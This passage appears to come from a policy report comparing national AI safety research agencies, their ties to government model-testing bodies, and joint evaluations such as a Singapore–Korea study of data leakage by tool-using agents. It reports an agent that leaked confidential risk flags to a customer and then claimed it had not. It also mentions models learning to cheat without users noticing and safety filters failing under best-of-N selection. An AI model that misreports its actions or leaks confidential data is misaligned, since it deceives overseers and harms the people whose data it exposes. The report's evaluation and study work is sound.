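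- **Through interaction:** People give feedback during development. In the demonstration, users could change a model's parameters and get new predictions.

"Guarantee" is a strong word for some of these. A picture of how a model decides may help an inspector, but it doesn't limit what the model will do. In best-of-N sampling, a safety filter checks the generated output, and the safety hacking results show how such a filter can fail when a system selects heavily among the answers that pass.

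DFKI's certification laboratory, CertLab, aims to develop criteria for certifying AI systems and to put those criteria into use. It draws on almost 20 years of experience assessing the security of IT products. According to DFKI's *CertLab*, the criteria will focus particularly on whether people can control and explain a system, and whether it is robust, safe and fair. This comparison counts the criteria as plans, unlike the testing tools that DFKI has already built for MISSION KI.

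### Canada's model tests and alignment projects

Canada's institutes have worked more directly on leading commercial models. The Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and China's DeepSeek-R1, on 16 benchmarks. Many measured ability, such as answering difficult questions or fixing software. Others were about safety, such as AgentHarm, which measures how a model responds to harmful requests when it can act as an agent, and capture-the-flag exercises, which measure its hacking skills. o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused harmful requests more often than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Vector also worked with Google DeepMind to publish and independently validate the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

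Newer models have overtaken all 11, so the rankings are now mostly of historical interest. The code should stay useful longer, because Vector published it and anyone can run it on a newer model.

Mila's AI Safety Studio works on companion chatbots and safeguards for vulnerable users (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). These chatbots run on general-purpose models, but they can harm a lonely teenager even if they aren't especially capable.

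Amii's two alignment grants, announced in February (Amii, 2026), are closer to the usual concerns of AI safety. So far, both are funded projects. Linglong Kong is studying how a model that starts out with the right goal can learn to cheat or drift from its purpose without the user noticing. Kong will test whether a statistical method that corrects the model through continuous training can prevent this. Bei Jiang is working on failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Jiang plans to estimate such risks with statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events.

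### Do public agencies neglect frontier risks?

The obvious criticism of these programmes is that they do plenty of trustworthy AI research but little on the risks of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. The table shows the work from each programme that comes closest to addressing those risks. It leaves out the Korea AI Safety Institute, ETRI's government evaluation body.

| Organisation | Typical output | Closest to frontier risks |
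|---|---|---|
| A*STAR | Papers on attacks, defences, privacy and bias | Red-teaming of language models that search the web |
| RIKEN AIP | Papers on machine learning theory, with some on privacy, fairness and alignment | Safety hacking; the project on misalignment |
| ETRI | Testing standards | The planned red-teaming standard |
| DFKI | Certification methods and test tools | Research on guarantees for general-purpose agents |
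| Mila, Vector and Amii | Model evaluations and funded projects | Tests for dangerous capabilities; the alignment grants |

The charge is mostly right about A*STAR, RIKEN AIP, ETRI and DFKI. It is weaker for Canada, although much of the Canadian evidence consists of new projects. Some research on small models is still worthwhile. The mathematics of safety hacking applies to models of any size, and may matter more as developers use more computing power for each answer. The attack on GPT-4.5 also shows that researchers can sometimes study a company's models without its cooperation.

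The agencies can answer that they are mandated to work on reliable AI in deployed systems. A*STAR CFAR's *Foundations for Trustworthy and Safe Intelligence Workshop*, for example, included robust learning, privacy, reliable generative models and responsible deployment among its topics. ETRI says its specification provides the kind of testing methods that Korean and European law require for high-risk AI. A biased hiring tool or an unreliable medical device can also hurt people now, whatever happens with more capable models later.

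This is a good answer for ETRI and DFKI, whose work is largely applied, but a less convincing one for RIKEN AIP and CFAR, whose basic research mandates give them considerable freedom to choose their problems. CFAR has a research theme on autonomous agents that keep improving, so their risks are a natural subject for it. Canada's AI safety research programme also shows that a public mandate can include frontier risks, since it explicitly covers the loss of human control over AI.

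## How each is tied to the body that tests AI for its government

An agency can do AI safety research for years without ever testing a model for its government. Most governments have given that job to a dedicated evaluation body. Four kinds of tie between an agency and such a body are worth looking for:

- Legal home: the evaluation body is part of the agency.
- Shared staff: the agency lends people to the evaluation body, or its researchers sit on the body's committees.
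- Grants: the evaluation body pays for research at the agency.
- Joint tests: the agency's people help to design, run or analyse tests of models.

Work on tests is the best evidence that an agency evaluates models. A grant is much weaker evidence, since the money may be for something else. The testing body's legal home can also mislead, because the host agency's other laboratories may have nothing to do with testing. Staff ties are the hardest to find, as agencies seldom announce staff loans. An empty cell for one of these ties in a comparison table should mean that the tie is unconfirmed, not absent.

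### Korea

ETRI has the closest tie, since the Korea AI Safety Institute is legally part of it. The institute opened in November 2024 with eight people on loan from ETRI, and planned to have 18 by January and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Business Daily.

By September 2026 the institute's evaluation office had six people testing models and one handling legal questions, according to figures that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained and 김 reported. The testers run each model themselves to see whether it can help with hacking or give out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get around its safeguards. They have five GPU servers, two of them rented from a commercial cloud. Lee's office considers this too little to test models with trillions of parameters properly.

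According to Lee's office, Japan has 31 people and plans to reach 60 this year and about 200 in the long run, while the United States has 34 and plans to have 80. Korea's six are only the technical evaluators in one office, whereas the Japanese and American figures may include other kinds of staff. The UK's AI Security Institute is a closer comparison, with over 100 technical staff out of about 200, although some of them presumably do research instead of testing.

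### Singapore and A*STAR's known ties

IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre at NTU share the work of the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI). IMDA is the government agency in charge and handles policy and relations with other countries. The Digital Trust Centre leads research, and the two work together on the technical side. Singapore AISI describes this arrangement on its website without naming A*STAR.

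The Digital Trust Centre's NTU page lists six research projects relevant to the institute. Three are NTU's, two are A*STAR's and one is the National University of Singapore's. One A*STAR project is the work on fairness testing, which the centre considers relevant to red-teaming. The other is about how far people can trust systems that learn by trial and error, and the centre links it to disinformation and hallucination.

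A*STAR also advertised for a CFAR scientist to help run another Digital Trust Centre project, on sharing data through cloud services without exposing private information. The project ties CFAR to the centre, whose remit includes data sharing, but it has little to do with testing models.

A*STAR has a research tie to the Digital Trust Centre, probably through grants, but these three projects don't show that it tests models for the government. It may have other ties, such as staff on loan or a contract with IMDA. Test reports may not reveal them, because people who work for the institute can sign as "Singapore AI Safety Institute" even if another organisation employs them. Asking A*STAR and IMDA directly would be more reliable.

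A research agency can contribute to government AI testing without housing the body that does it, as in Australia. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers from five organisations with providing technical expertise for an international test of AI models in ten languages. One of the five is Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. A similar credit for A*STAR would be much better evidence of a tie to Singapore's testing body than a grant would.

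### Canada, Japan and Germany

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of the federal innovation department. The institute's publication *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists joint testing with other countries among the government-directed projects, which the National Research Council (NRC) leads (Government of Canada, 2025). The NRC is therefore the Canadian research body most likely to be involved in official tests. It has a formal role in Canada's institute, while A*STAR is not known to have one in Singapore's.

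Mila, Vector and Amii are tied to the Canadian institute mainly through people and grants. CIFAR's safety programme has a research council with two co-directors and nine other members, who come from the three institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The council meets monthly and helps to guide the programme, which funded 12 projects in 2025, for a total of C$2.4 million according to Davidson. These ties do not make Mila a government tester, even when one of its professors sits on the council and another receives a grant.

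Japan's government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, not RIKEN. The institute's clearest research tie is to the National Institute of Informatics, whose centre for language models developed one of the three datasets in the ten-language test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

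The formal roles of RIKEN and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) are still unclear. AIST may have the closer tie to the testing body because the industry ministry oversees both AIST and the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Either institute could lend staff or do contract research without being named in a test report. The table should leave both roles open until they are confirmed.

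Germany's institute is the newest. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create it, and the government announced its launch on 31 August. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that it was starting in Berlin, although its long-term location is undecided. For now it is a "virtual" institute that draws on two existing agencies, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety.

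DFKI is not one of those two agencies, but it could still become a contractor or research partner of the institute. Policy proposals would have the institute conduct research and contribute to technical standards, and CERTAIN already works on certification requirements. An analyst should check DFKI's role again once the institute has a permanent structure.

### Who does the work in joint tests

Most of these evaluation bodies also test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. The network has ten members, including Singapore, Japan, Korea and Canada. By October 2026 it had published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025.

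*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member of the network did. The table gives the paper's counts for the four countries in this comparison that are members.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Other recorded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Annotation guides, scoring tools, overall analysis |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | Translation, analysis of Japanese results |
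| Korea | 0 | 1 | Translation, analysis of Korean results and cybersecurity records |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | Translation and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, analysis of cybersecurity records |

The pilot makes Singapore's lead look slightly larger than it is, because its report names only the three countries that led it: Singapore, the UK and the US. The counts for Japan, Korea and Canada therefore cover only two exercises. A zero means only that the reports mention no such role. The counts also exclude Canada's later work with Singapore on whether AI judges are consistent across languages.

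Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part of the February 2025 exercise. The members translated over 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them in all ten languages on two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. A language model judged the answers, and people who knew each language then checked its judgements.

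Most non-English results were within about 10–15% of the English ones. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Often, the judge had accepted a harmful answer because it began with a warning.

Canada ran no models but still made a useful contribution. Its Cantonese reviewers pointed out, for example, that a prompt meant to test copyright violation with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Someone who only ran the models could easily have missed this. Both models are now old, so their scores matter less than the lessons about method.

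In the exercise on agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those for cybersecurity. Korea, which had only translated and analysed in February, now ran its own variations, changing the model's size and the randomness of its answers. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists seven Korean contributors. Four of them made up the entire Korean team on a later study with Singapore, so Korea's testing seems to depend on a very small group.

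### The Singapore–Korea test of AI agents

The later study is the best evidence of what the Singaporean and Korean institutes can do themselves. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, when nobody is attacking them. Each institute designed six of the 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees, processing refunds and moving code to a public site.

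The institutes agreed on the tasks and scoring criteria, but each built its own test set-up. Both ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the human user and judged the results. A run passed only if the agent did everything correctly and met every safety criterion that applied. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Agent model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's set-up | Singapore's tasks, Korea's set-up | Korea's tasks, Singapore's set-up | Korea's tasks, Korea's set-up |
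|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The two institutes agree quite well on this measure, although Baek and colleagues stress how hard it is to reproduce results with a different set-up. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the difference is almost entirely in correctness. Model B was fully correct in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's set-up and 21 of 60 in Korea's, but fully safe in 60 and 59. On Korea's tasks, the agreement is even better than it looks, because Singapore's percentages leave out 17 runs that didn't finish. If those runs count as failures, the two set-ups are within two percentage points of each other for every model.

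Agents could complete a task correctly and still act unsafely. In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which are confidential. In Singapore's set-up, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run, but none of their runs was fully safe. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags on the account, told the customer about them anyway, and then reported that it had not.

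The study's main weakness is that both institutes used the same model as judge, so they could have made the same scoring mistakes. People reviewed only a 10% sample of the runs.

All eight researchers give one of the two safety institutes as their affiliation. Anyone who counts ETRI's research by searching for its name could therefore miss the Korean half of this study, even though the Korean institute is part of ETRI.

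### Should a research agency house the evaluator?

Lee, the Korean lawmaker, thinks that being part of ETRI makes it harder for the AI Safety Institute to hire experts and to evaluate models independently. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over hiring. When the institute opened, Asia Business Daily described its shortage of staff as a limitation of setting it up under ETRI. The newspaper added that the British institute reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won (about US$140,000), which made it easier to attract good people.

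Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as evaluators using their own judgement and publishing without undue influence from AI developers or their infrastructure providers. They say evaluators also need to be able to run and repeat tests, and their institution has to last. Lee's figures are mostly about the ability to run tests. Six evaluators and five servers are very few for this work, but they don't show that ETRI has influenced a result, and 김 reports no case in which it did.

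Legal independence would not fix the shortage by itself, since a separate institute with the same budget would still be small and have to pay for its own administration. The American evaluation body is also part of a larger agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and still plans to more than double its staff. More money and freer hiring rules would probably help Korea more than a new legal status, although a new status may be the easiest way to get them.

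The main arguments for a host agency are speed and expertise. ETRI could lend eight people on the first day, when a new body would still have been recruiting. Germany's experience also supports starting inside existing agencies. Its institute was reportedly operating by early August, about two months after the decision to create it, and the government can settle its permanent form later.

A research agency also has an advantage over a regulator as host, because AI companies may be reluctant to share information with a regulator. For this reason, German interest groups want Germany's new institute to be clearly separate from the two regulators it now draws on. ETRI, however, develops AI itself and works with industry, so it would have an interest in the result if the Korean institute ever had to test a system that ETRI helped to build. A public rule excluding ETRI from such tests would remove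 much of this conflict of interest without a new law.

In Germany, the debate over legal form is closely linked to pay. Pralle and colleagues discuss making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, which could give it more flexibility over salaries and spending. DFKI is also a limited company, but it has private shareholders, which would be a serious problem for an official evaluator because some of them might sell or use the systems it tests.

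Singapore's evaluator is outside A*STAR, but it is not free of conflicts of interest. IMDA is responsible for both AI safety policy and the growth of the country's digital industry, so it could face pressure to be lenient with local companies. Moving the evaluator into A*STAR would not obviously help, because A*STAR also has an economic mission.
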